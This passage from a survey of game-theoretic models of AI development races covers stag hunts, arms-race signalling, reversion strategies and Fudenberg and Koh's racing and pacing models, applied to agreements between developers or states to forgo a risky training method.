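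Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Root finds that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a game with the same structure as the variant in which the harm falls once. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the chance of losing control is high enough. The essay replies to the commentator Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That is true only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is 9 times as bad, the prisoner's dilemma ends at a 10 percent chance of doom, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 percent. The payoff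 from losing the race does not affect this threshold.

Crossing the threshold makes an agreement possible, but it may still be hard to reach. If losing control is 9 times as bad and has a 15 percent chance of happening, a side should hold back only if it is at least about 63 percent sure that the other will. The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the difficult part.

The stag hunt also depends on the assumption that the first superintelligence determines the outcome, so the loser's AI adds no danger. In a comment below the essay, the author agrees that relaxing this assumption could make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. If each side's AI carried the same independent risk of doom, and doom were again 9 times as bad as winning is good, the game would be a stag hunt only for risks between 10 and about 11 percent. Above that range, each side would hold back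 even if the other built.

Other critics of the prisoner's dilemma reading question the value of winning the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states overestimate what they would gain from racing, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions the assumption that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and warns that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Either danger would make being ahead less valuable and bring the game closer to a stag hunt.

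### When one side leads

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds a frontrunner and a laggard, two states that each pause or race. "Pausing" means developing with maximum safety, and one of the two still wins, so the choice is closer to forgoing a risky method than to stopping work. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by C. If the winner takes everything, a state that loses without a catastrophe gets 0.

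Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be 0.15 divided by the model's measure of technological uncertainty. If its rival pauses, a state does best by pausing when

C > (1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/0.15 − 1.

If its rival races, pausing is best when

C > 0.85(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/0.15 − 1.

For evenly matched states and an uncertainty of 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. Between the thresholds they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Pausing can be dominant because a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe. A lone racer wins about 82 percent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 12 percent, compared with 15 percent when both race.

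More uncertainty about the technology helps restraint. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting safety then adds less to a developer's chance of winning. This uncertainty makes the outcome of the race more random, and it differs from a developer's doubt about whether a particular method works.

A large lead gives the players different incentives. If the frontrunner would win nine times in ten when both choose alike, then for C between about 1.0 and 3.7 the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does. The frontrunner already expects to win and gains little from extra speed, but for the laggard, taking the risk is almost the only way to win. A rule against a risky method could fail in the same way if the leading developer is content to do without the method but a weaker one relies on it to catch up.

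### More firms and gradual choices

Developers can also choose how much to slow down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms if the market is below a critical size, but in larger markets they race even though the expected value is negative.

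Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the model's authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether it took part or not, so it may as well try to win. The variant with a harm of 11 shows the same behaviour on a small scale, where two developers who distrust each other both use the method and each lose 9, because a developer that held back alone would lose 19.

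Extra resources speed up AGI whether there are few firms or many, but their effect on safety reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, giving firms more resources may make development safer when there are few of them, because they can then do more safety work. A limit on computing power could therefore make development less safe in a small industry.

The model also gives firms a selfish reason to call for regulation, since common limits relieve the pressure on each to keep up. It even gives one firm a reason to slow down alone, if it can commit to this convincingly, because its competitors should then slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that this response achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's model of three labs, when one lab adopts the pace that would be best for them jointly, the others slow only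 part of the way to it.

Gan also divides the excess speed between two causes, the prize and each lab's disregard for the danger it imposes on others. In the main calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when labs race and about 4 percent under a common rule. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than nine-tenths of that gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest's share is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the racing risk is set at 25 percent. These shares are only as reliable as their inputs. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario and chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at an assumed speed.

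One of Gan's remedies is for all labs to publish their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the jointly best pace. Immediate sharing might also protect a rule against a risky method, because developers who had to share every test result would gain little from testing in secret. But they could still keep a good result to themselves, and Gan notes that real labs publish late and hold some research back.

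### Disagreement about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the harm a catastrophe would cause as an objective fact and leaves differing beliefs to future work. The variants of the running example show how much the results depend on these assumptions.

Suppose the harm occurs only once, even if both use the method. A estimates it at 20 and B at 6, and each knows the other's estimate. B does better by using the method whatever A does. A would hold back if it trusted B to do the same, but since B will use the method, A does better by using it too. By their own estimates, A then loses 18 and B loses 4. Both would have preferred a ban, but B's lower estimate is enough to make one unworkable.

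If instead each user adds to the harm, the cautious developer can be the only one to abstain. Suppose A estimates the harm at 12 per user and B estimates it at 6. A abstains whatever B does, and B uses the method and gains 4 by its own estimate. B has no reason to sign a ban, because A already abstains without one. A could bargain only by threatening to use a method that it believes would hurt itself.

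In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the same split can occur between evenly matched states. With an uncertainty of 0.1, a state that puts the harm from a catastrophe at 10 pauses even if its rival puts it at 1 and races. A state that puts the harm at 5 also races against that rival, so moderate worry about the danger does not stop a state from racing against a rival that has little.

The people who run AI companies give different estimates of the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and infers that cooperation should be possible given these leaders' own views. That depends on how high their estimates are. Suppose winning is worth 1 and doom is worth −9. A leader who puts the risk at 15 percent expects to lose 0.5 by building alone,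 while one who puts it at 5 percent expects to gain 0.5. The second would build whatever the first did, and the first would then build too. If both valued doom at −99, both would expect to lose by building alone and could cooperate without agreeing on the probability.

Leaders may also weigh doom against winning differently. A commenter on the essay suggested that fast progress could let an individual live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The author replied that the heads of AI labs might well take this into account. A leader who did would value winning more and hold back only if the risk were greater.

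*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that perceived danger determines the decision and has been rising. It cites open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, but none of these shows how decision-makers weigh a catastrophe against the prize. The essay also concedes that investment levels suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk. Abraham and colleagues add that a shared assessment would have to be common knowledge, with each side aware that the other holds it. Otherwise, two developers who both put a one-off harm at 11 would return to using the method as soon as each saw more than a 9 percent chance that the other was unconvinced.

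Agreement on the danger also becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If each developer has an independent one-in-five chance of estimating the harm to be too low to deter it, the chance that at least one does so is 36 percent with two developers and 67 percent with five. If the harm occurs only once, no matter how many developers use the method, one such developer is enough to remove the others' reason to hold back.

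## Models in which developers doubt each other's payoffs

A developer that thinks a risky method is not worth using may still use it because it suspects that a rival has concluded the opposite. The rival may foresee this and use the method too. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated such a spiral with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to. The political scientist Robert Jervis blamed such spirals partly on people who do not understand them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that players who understand them perfectly can still end up in one, even if each is almost certain that the other would prefer peace.

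### How a small fear spreads

In Baliga and Sjöström's game, two players decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building costs a player c, which it knows and its rival does not. A player that builds alone gains μ from having the better arsenal, and a player that is alone in not building loses d. These are one player's payoffs:

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
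| **Builds** | −c | μ − c |
| **Does not build** | −d | 0 |

The cost c is the player's type. It can include political and moral costs as well as money. Both players know the range of possible costs and how likely each is, and the two players' costs are independent. The highest possible cost is below d, so any player builds if it is sure that its rival will. A player with a cost below μ builds whatever its rival does. Two players with costs above μ face a stag hunt, in which both prefer that neither builds.

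Let p be the chance that the rival builds. A player expects (1 − p)μ − c from building and −pd from not building, so it builds if

c < (1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose that every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, μ is 0.05 and d is 1.2. Only 5 percent of types always build. A player with a cost of 0.08 would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, but it has to allow for that 5 percent. The threshold for building is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.2, or 0.1075, so this player builds too. Its rival can work this out and now puts the chance of facing an armed opponent at 10.75 percent or more, which raises the threshold to about 0.17. Further rounds raise it to 0.25, 0.34 and 0.44, and in the tenth round it passes 1, so every type builds. If μ is only 0.001, so that one type in a thousand always builds, the reasoning takes 30 rounds, but every type still ends up building.

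Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition for this result. Let F(c) be the chance that a player's cost is at most c. If F(c)d is at least c for every possible cost, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however small μ is. Suppose instead that some types held back. Then a borderline type with cost c* would be indifferent between building and holding back, and all types with lower costs would build. Its cost would equal (1 − F(c*))μ + F(c*)d, which is more than F(c*)d and so contradicts the condition. If the two players had different borderlines, the same argument would apply to the lower one.

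The condition fails if low costs are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a cost below c is c² instead of c, with μ and d as before. About 0.25 percent of types then always build, and there is an equilibrium in which only 0.28 percent build. Mutual building remains an equilibrium, so the players reach the better outcome only if they expect it.

Types that never build also limit the spread. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, a later paper by Baliga and Sjöström, adds such types to the game. If d is 0.9 and costs again run evenly from 0 to 1, a player with a cost above 0.9 would rather be the only one without weapons than build them. The borderline cost solves c = 0.05(1 − c) + 0.9c, which gives one third. So one third of types build, compared with all of them when d was 1.2, and neither player builds in four out of nine pairings.

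Fear spreads only if both players are in doubt. Suppose d is 1.2 and everyone knows one player's cost, which is above 0.1075, as it is for 89 percent of types. In one equilibrium, that player holds back and its rival builds only if its own cost is below 0.05. If such a player could prove its payoffs, both players could therefore hold back 95 percent of the time. Fear also spreads only if there are intermediate types. Baliga and Sjöström note that in an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, where states are either greedy or merely seek security, a few greedy states give the others no reason to arm.

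### Why players can believe cheap talk

Cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, seems useless here because every type wants its rival not to build and so wants to seem peaceful. Suppose players with a low cost of building said "hawk" and those with a high cost said "dove". A low-cost player that said "hawk" would frighten its rival into building, so it would do better to say "dove". Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race remains certain under a simple code like this.

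Their solution is an equilibrium in which only intermediate types say "hawk". With μ at 0.05 and d at 1.2, these are the types with costs between about 0.21 and 0.36. Types with lower costs say "dove" and then build. Types with higher costs say "dove" and hold back if the rival also says "dove". If both players say "hawk", neither builds, and if their messages differ, both build. The table gives the average payoffs of three types from each plan.

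| Player's cost | Says "dove", then builds | Says "hawk", builds unless the rival says it too | Says "dove", builds only if the rival says "hawk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | **0.01** | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| 0.30 | −0.27 | **−0.25** | −0.30 |
| 0.80 | −0.77 | −0.68 | **−0.37** |

The player with a cost of 0.02 will build anyway and only wants its rival to stay unarmed. The rival does so 64 percent of the time if the player says "dove", but only 15 percent of the time if it says "hawk". The player with a cost of 0.80 strongly prefers not to build, so it accepts a 21 percent risk of facing a rival that says "dove" and then builds. The player with a cost of 0.30 cares most about matching its rival, and after saying "hawk" it always knows what the rival will do.

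The messages stop fear from spreading because they rule out the intermediate types. After two "dove" messages, each player knows that its rival's cost is either below 0.21 or above 0.36. The chance that the rival builds is about 25 percent, so a player builds only if its own cost is below 0.33. No remaining type has a cost between 0.21 and 0.33, so only the types below 0.21 build.

With talk, neither player builds 43 percent of the time, both build 30 percent of the time, and one builds alone 27 percent of the time. Without talk, both always build. If μ falls to 0.001, so that only one type in a thousand always builds, these figures become 85, 3 and 12 percent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of anyone building approaches zero as such types become rarer, even though the messages bind nobody. But the decline is slow. At μ = 0.001, somebody still builds in about 15 percent of pairings,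 and the usual victim is a sincere dove. Baliga and Sjöström compare the false dove to Hitler, who in 1935 signed an agreement limiting the German navy to 35 percent of the British one.

### When talk fails or makes conflict likelier

When d is 1.2, this use of messages stops being an equilibrium once more than about 8 percent of types always build. Even below that level, players may ignore each other's messages, and then the arms race returns. In another equilibrium with informative messages, peace holds only about half the time, no matter how rare the types that always build are. If the players know they are in a prisoner's dilemma, messages have no effect, because each player builds regardless of what it hears.

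Limits on what players can do can also hinder honest communication. Fey, Kim and Rothenberg (2007), in *Pre-play Communication in Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, study players who choose how much to do, not just whether to act. If the amounts are unlimited, players can almost always communicate honestly, because each can adjust its own action to offset the other's and gains nothing by misleading the other. If amounts cannot be negative, players whose efforts substitute for one another, such as allies paying for a common defence, cannot be fully honest and may be unable to communicate at all. Communication is easier in an arms race, where each player responds in kind, though an upper limit on arms makes it harder there too. Developers that promise to spend on safety may be in the allies' position if each can spend less when the other spends more.

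An outsider's message can make conflict more likely. Baliga and Sjöström's later paper opens with Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada. In its model, an extremist knows player A's cost and wants A to build, but would prefer that player B did not. The extremist can only make public statements, and everyone knows what it wants. It makes a provocative statement only if A would build when it expects B to build, but would otherwise hold back. B concludes from the statement that A is about to build, so B builds too unless it is a type that never does. A expects this and builds.

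The extremist also does harm by staying silent, because B then infers that A is not one of the wavering types that would have held back. When d is 0.9, the extremist provokes B 16 percent of the time. When it stays silent, B builds 71 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if there were no extremist. Overall, the extremist's presence raises the chance that both build from 11 to 61 percent and lowers the chance that neither does from 44 to 5 percent.

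Every type of A and B would be better off without the extremist. In another equilibrium both ignore the extremist, but they may find it hard to reach, because a player that plans to build has as much reason to appeal for calm as one that doesn't, and a leader who overlooks a provocation may look weak at home. An outsider who wants peace cannot undo this harm in the game, because the outsider would send the calming message whatever A's cost, and B would learn nothing from it. Among AI developers, the provocateur could be an investor or research manager who knows the results of a company's secret trial, wants the company to use the method, and leaks a hint to the press.

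### What rivals know in a technology race

Talk and leaks change what developers know about each other, and more knowledge can either slow a race or speed it up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states. It adds luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which competitors give up safety for performance. Its measure of decisiveness is zero if the states have equal chances of winning whatever they do, and it rises as a small lead has more effect on those chances.

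In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that don't know even their own capability never run a greater risk of disaster than states that each know only their own. A state in the first group doubts whether its resources contribute to progress at all, much as a developer might doubt an untried method. It cannot tell whether cutting corners would help or hurt it, so it cuts fewer. Private knowledge can therefore make a race more dangerous, but it can also prevent waste. In the running example, private tests spared developers a method that did not work. The models give different net effects because each includes only one of these two effects.

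When both states' capabilities are revealed, states that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are close give up safety to get ahead. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches 6, and more dangerous above that. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that gives up a tenth of its safety while its equally capable rival gives up none wins about 65 percent of the time. Openness would therefore help most early on, while nobody is sure what leads to success.

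Whether Gan's proposal for immediate publication works therefore depends on what developers publish. If they revealed their progress but not their methods, they could discover that they were nearly level and still have a reason to race.

The danger increases if the loser's carelessness matters as well as the winner's. Suppose neither state knows its capability, losing to a rival is nearly as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 0.9), and the race pushes safety below the maximum even when only the winner's safety level counts. If both states' safety levels count equally instead, each state chooses only 55 percent of its previous level, because it gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

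Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about missiles it did not have. The United States believed it was behind and built over 1,000 by 1965, although in 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. These cases fit the model but hardly test it, because the missile race was about how many weapons each side built and not how much safety they gave up, which is what the model covers. In *Information in risky technology races*, a summary for a general audience, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

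### Signals that cost something

If cheap talk is not enough, a developer could back its words with something it stands to lose. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The restraint they discuss is not using an advantage already gained, whereas a developer would be giving up a method that might bring one. In both cases, the other side has to judge whether it can believe the promise.

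In their games, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and state B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B does not attack, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The signal can take four forms, which differ in when they reduce A's payoff.

| Signal | When A pays | Can it make the promise credible? |
|---|---|---|
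| Tying hands, such as staking a reputation | Only on breaking the promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | At once, but A recovers it by keeping the promise | Yes, on the same condition |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever A does later | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever A does | No |

Sunk and installment costs fail because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an early war than a restrained one does, so it will accept any loss a restrained state would accept and exploit its advantage later. Tying hands and reducible costs can work without revealing whether A is aggressive or restrained. Both types send the signal, and both keep the promise because they no longer gain by breaking it. These signals reveal A's type only in the special case where an aggressive state would rather fight at once than either accept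 the penalty or leave its advantage unused.

In the running example, breaking the ban is worth 7 after a successful secret test, so the deposit must be at least 7. If rivals have only an even chance of discovering a breach, it must be at least 14, and if the chance is one in ten, at least 70. Spending 5 on safety research would prove nothing about a developer's intentions. The rival's use of the method after a successful test lowers the developer's payoff by an average of 5.5 whether or not the developer keeps the ban, so one that planned to cheat would be willing to spend as much to prevent that use as an honest one.

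A deposit also requires an outside body to hold it and decide when the developer forfeits it, whereas a self-enforcing rule is meant to work without one. A developer can stake its reputation without such a body, but it loses nothing if its breach stays secret.

Patell and Guest also warn that a state's type can change. New leaders may take over, or power may change the ambitions of existing leaders. In their model, B stays at peace only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from exploitation. If exploitation would be ten times as bad as war, B tolerates a chance of at most 10 percent. For a developer, a successful private test can have the same effect as a change of leadership, and the chance of a successful test in the running example is 50 percent.

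The strongest assurance Patell and Guest consider is making the promise impossible to break. A developer might try to do this by committing to hardware or software that could not run the method. It would then have to prove that its known systems did not use the method and that it had no hidden systems, which Patell and Guest consider extremely difficult.

### A method whose value only its developer knows

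The arms race model applies to a training method if "building" means using the method and the private cost is the harm a developer bears minus what it earns from the method. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a private benefit works the same way in their model as a private cost.

Fear can spread only if a developer's best choice depends on what its rival does. In the running example, the best choice is the same whatever the rival does, so suspicion doesn't affect that choice. The best choice does depend on the rival in the variant where the harm occurs only once.

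Suppose this single harm is 9.5. Each developer learns from private tests what the method is worth to it before subtracting that harm, and every value from −2 to 10 is equally likely. A developer uses the method if its value exceeds 9.5 times the chance that the rival holds back. About 4 percent of developers have values above 9.5 and use the method whatever the rival does. Fear that the rival will use it raises the share to 20 percent but no further, because the rival may have found that the method does not work. If the method always brought some gain, with every value from 0 to 10 equally likely, 5 percent of developers would use it whatever the rival did, but fear would lead all of them to use it. A rule may therefore be harder to keep for a method that reliably helps a little than for one that often fails, even if both are equally dangerous.

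A developer whose trial failed could prove the failure to make its rival less likely to use the method. If the rival knew that the developer had nothing to gain, it would use the method only if its own value was above 9.5. But a claim of failure without proof would not be credible, because a developer whose trial succeeded would gain by making the same claim.

The "hawk" message applies less well to AI developers. Each of two developers would have to announce that it was inclined to use the method, and treat the other's announcement as a reason to hold back. The model shows that such a convention would hold once everyone expected it, but not how rival companies would come to expect it. Experimenters have since studied the model in the laboratory, where they can observe how people use such messages.

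The assumption that players' payoffs are unrelated also fits weapons better than training methods, because developers' chances of success with a method are probably linked. Baliga and Sjöström compare their model with one by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, in which players have nearly the same payoffs but observe them imperfectly. Each player then does what would be best if its rival were equally likely to build or not. With μ at 0.05 and d at 1.2, players build only if their cost is below 0.625, whereas every type builds when the costs are unrelated. Similar developers may have less to fear from each other than Baliga and Sjöström's model implies, provided the method's danger is large compared with its benefit.

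The largest difference is that an AI developer's rivals may never see which training methods it uses. New warships and missiles are hard to hide for long, so a country that sees none has some evidence that its rival is holding back. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) comes closer to the position of AI developers. It models two companies that pay to find out whether a technology is feasible before taking an irreversible step, and neither sees what the other has learned or done. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities, the concealment lasts for a fixed time and ends when a firm deploys its system. But a training method may stay hidden even after the product is on sale, because customers see what a model can do but not how the developer built it. So even after years of honest restraint, a rival that has observed no breach may be almost as suspicious as it was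 at the start.

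## Models of restraint over time without an outside enforcer

AI companies choose their training methods repeatedly, so a developer deciding whether to break a ban this quarter must consider what its rivals will do in later quarters. This can sustain a ban that would fail if the developers chose only once.

### The threat of reversion

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a developer gets 2 by using the method alone, 0 if both hold back and −2 if both use it. Suppose two developers face this choice every quarter. Each holds back until it discovers that the other has used the method, and from then on both use it. Game theorists call this response reversion, or a grim trigger when it is permanent. A developer that uses the method first gains 2 a quarter until the other finds out, then loses 2 every quarter after that.

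Whether the breach pays depends on how much the developer cares about the future. Let δ be its discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff a quarter from now. At δ = 0.9, a payoff a year away counts for about two-thirds of its size. If the other developer finds out after L quarters, the breach does not pay as long as

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

where T, R and P are the payoffs from using the method alone, from mutual restraint and from mutual use. Here the right-hand side is one half. At a discount factor of 0.9, a developer keeps the ban if a breach would come to light within six quarters, and breaks it if discovery would take seven.

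The threat is credible because a developer whose rival uses the method does best by using it too. But after a breach, both developers would do better to forgive it and start again, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaking the ban. The threat also fails if both know which quarter will be the last. Nobody can punish a breach in that quarter, so both break the ban then. That means neither has anything to lose by breaking it one quarter earlier, and so on back to the start. The threat would also fail if the method let its user win the race outright before anyone noticed. Even where the threat works, it is also an equilibrium for both to use the method in every quarter.

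Rivals will seldom be certain that a breach has occurred. More often they will see only something that a breach makes more likely. Cartels face the same problem. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a self-policing cartel with uncertain demand. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' sales, so it cannot tell whether a low price comes from cheating or weak demand. The firms restrict output while the price stays above a threshold. When it falls below, they compete for several periods and then return to restraint. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still break out when demand falls. These are necessary because a firm that expected its rivals to ignore a low price would start to cheat.

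A sudden improvement in a rival's model is just as ambiguous, since it could come from a forbidden method or from better data. Suppose a breach has some chance of setting off an alarm each quarter, and both developers see any alarm and then abandon restraint for good. With the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.9, an 11 percent chance of an alarm is enough to deter a breach if there are no false alarms. If there is a false alarm in 5 percent of quarters without a breach, the chance that a breach sets off an alarm must be 21 percent. If the false alarm rate is 10 percent, that chance must be 31 percent.

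False alarms also remove much of the ban's benefit. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the ban lasts 20 quarters on average, and the developers' discounted average loss is 0.62 a quarter, nearly a third of what they would lose with no ban. Shorter punishments reduce this loss but also deter less. If a breach sets off the alarm half the time, four quarters of reversion are enough to deter it, and the average loss falls to 0.27.

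### How far a race goes when stopping is final

The model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* does not use reversion. A firm that stops developing cannot start again, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. It keeps the profit from the technology it has already built, although a rival that continues developing erodes that profit. Only development creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

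A firm deciding whether to continue development compares the percentage rate at which development raises its profit with the hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all profits. Fudenberg and Koh use this comparison to find limits on the race when each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped. The race goes at least as far as a monopolist would take the technology. It goes no further than what they call the ceiling, the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop if it wrongly believed that the rival would stay where it was.

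In one of their examples, two firms split a prize according to how advanced their technologies are. With one set of values they plot, the race ends between 1.9 and 3.5 units of technology. If the split did not depend on technology, the race would end at 1.0.

The proof of the ceiling has two steps. Suppose first that one firm has already stopped and the other has just reached the ceiling. The belief that the rival will stay put is now true, so the active firm stops. A rival that stopped at a lower level gives the active firm no reason to go further, because the model assumes that a less advanced rival never raises the percentage return on a firm's own development.

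Suppose both firms are still active at the ceiling and one plans to continue. If it stops instead, its rival sees this and, by the first step, stops too, which ends the danger and leaves the two level. If it continues, at best its rival advances no further, and at the ceiling even that would not justify the extra risk. The rival may also advance and prolong the danger, which would be worse. The firm therefore stops. The argument extends to more than two firms, since each knows that the remaining ones will see it stop and will stop too.

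The lower limit holds because the last active firm has at least as much to gain from continuing as a monopolist would. In equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times below it, because if both were to stop together below the ceiling, either could gain by continuing a little longer than the other.

In this model, the race ends without promises or punishments because each firm knows that if it stops, the other will see that and want to stop too.

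### Slow news and doubtful rivals

If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the critical delay in an example with a constant hazard h. Let r be the discount rate, a the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. In this example, h exceeds a, so the firms would stop immediately if each could see the other stop. But racing forever becomes an equilibrium once the average delay before a rival learns of a stop exceeds (h − a + b)/(ra).

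With their values of 1 for the hazard h, 0.1 for r, 0.5 for a and 0.25 for b, the limit is 15 units of time. If the unit is a year, the firms can tolerate an average delay of 15 years in receiving news, but only because racing has a 63 percent chance of causing disaster within the first year. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 7 years. A higher hazard raises the limit because it lowers the value of continuing to race.

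Even when news travels fast enough to rule out a permanent race, each firm would prefer to stop second, because it would then have the more advanced technology when the danger ends. Each firm therefore waits for the other to stop, and development runs past the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh show that, with fast enough detection, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

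They then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. In the same example with an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational and would stop if that paid:

- Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may all stop at once or all race forever, and either outcome is an equilibrium.
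- Above about 17 percent, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems set to race on, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is the type that never stops, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4 percent. However, there is then a 75 percent chance that at least one of the two firms is that type, and in this example one such firm makes disaster certain. The trust thresholds are low, and the tolerable delay was long, because the hazard is so high that a firm gives up little by stopping alone.

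Faster detection can first hurt and then help. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 percent.

| Average delay before a rival learns of a stop | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Stopping together or racing forever |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 years | Racing forever only |
| Less than 0.56 years | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

When firms learn slowly whether a rival has stopped, a firm that waits to find out may risk disaster for years, so it does better to stop on the agreed date and hope its rival does too. When they learn moderately fast, waiting adds little enough risk to be worthwhile, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. When they learn very fast, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow almost at once.

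A ban on a training method differs from this model in two ways. A developer can resume using the method at any time, a possibility Fudenberg and Koh leave to later work. Rivals would also have to learn that a developer was not using the method, which is harder than noticing that it had closed a research programme.

### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each change their speed of development at any time, between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, so even a pause is dangerous until safety catches up. Firms that "race" always develop at full speed. Firms that "pace" develop at speed g once their capability is level with safety, so they run no risk. A rule that allowed an opaque method only once researchers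 could check its reasoning would be a form of pacing.

Take two firms that are level with each other and with safety, and suppose that the hazard is a constant h whenever capability is ahead. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(a − b), and the future is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)) times current profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at a − b, but the firms must also discount for the chance of disaster. The future is then worth 1/(r + h − (a − b)). Pacing is worth at least as much when

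h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that racing brings when both firms do it, and h is what they pay for it.

This inequality compares two outcomes for the firms jointly. It does not say which one they will reach. A firm facing a rival that will race whatever happens makes a different comparison. By slowing to the speed of safety while it leads, it gives up growth of (1 − g)a in its own profit, and its rival's progress costs it the same either way. Slowing pays only if h exceeds (1 − g)a, which is a higher bar. With invented values of 0.2 a year for a, 0.1 for b and one half for g, the two questions have these answers:

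| Annual hazard | What both firms prefer | Equilibria among the two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Pacing | Racing and pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing | Pacing |

In the middle range, two firms can be stuck in a race even though both would rather pace. If r is 0.15 and the hazard is 8 percent, pacing is worth 10 times current profit and racing only 7.7, but neither firm can end the race by slowing down alone. In this range, the threat to race forever if either firm starts racing is enough to sustain pacing. When rivals see each other's progress immediately, the firm that starts racing gets no head start, so it gets only the payoff from mutual racing.

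Faster safety research favours pacing, because racing then brings less extra growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the invented example, both firms would prefer pacing at any hazard above 2 percent. Pausing becomes less attractive the further capability is already ahead of safety. At a hazard of 8 percent, evenly matched firms would pause for safety to catch up only if that took less than about 2.3 years. If it took longer, they would do better to keep racing, so an agreement could come too late to be worth keeping.

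In the hidden-progress version of the model, a firm deploys its internal AI models after a fixed lag, and until then they earn no profits and create no danger. A firm can race in secret during the lag and keeps its lead even after its rival starts racing. With the same invented values, the longest lag at which pacing is sustainable rises steeply with the hazard, from about one year at 5.5 percent to two years at 6 percent and eight years at 8 percent. Pacing is sustainable at any lag when the hazard is above 10 percent, whereas below 5 percent it always fails because the firms prefer to race. Racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, even at hazards where it would not be if progress were visible.

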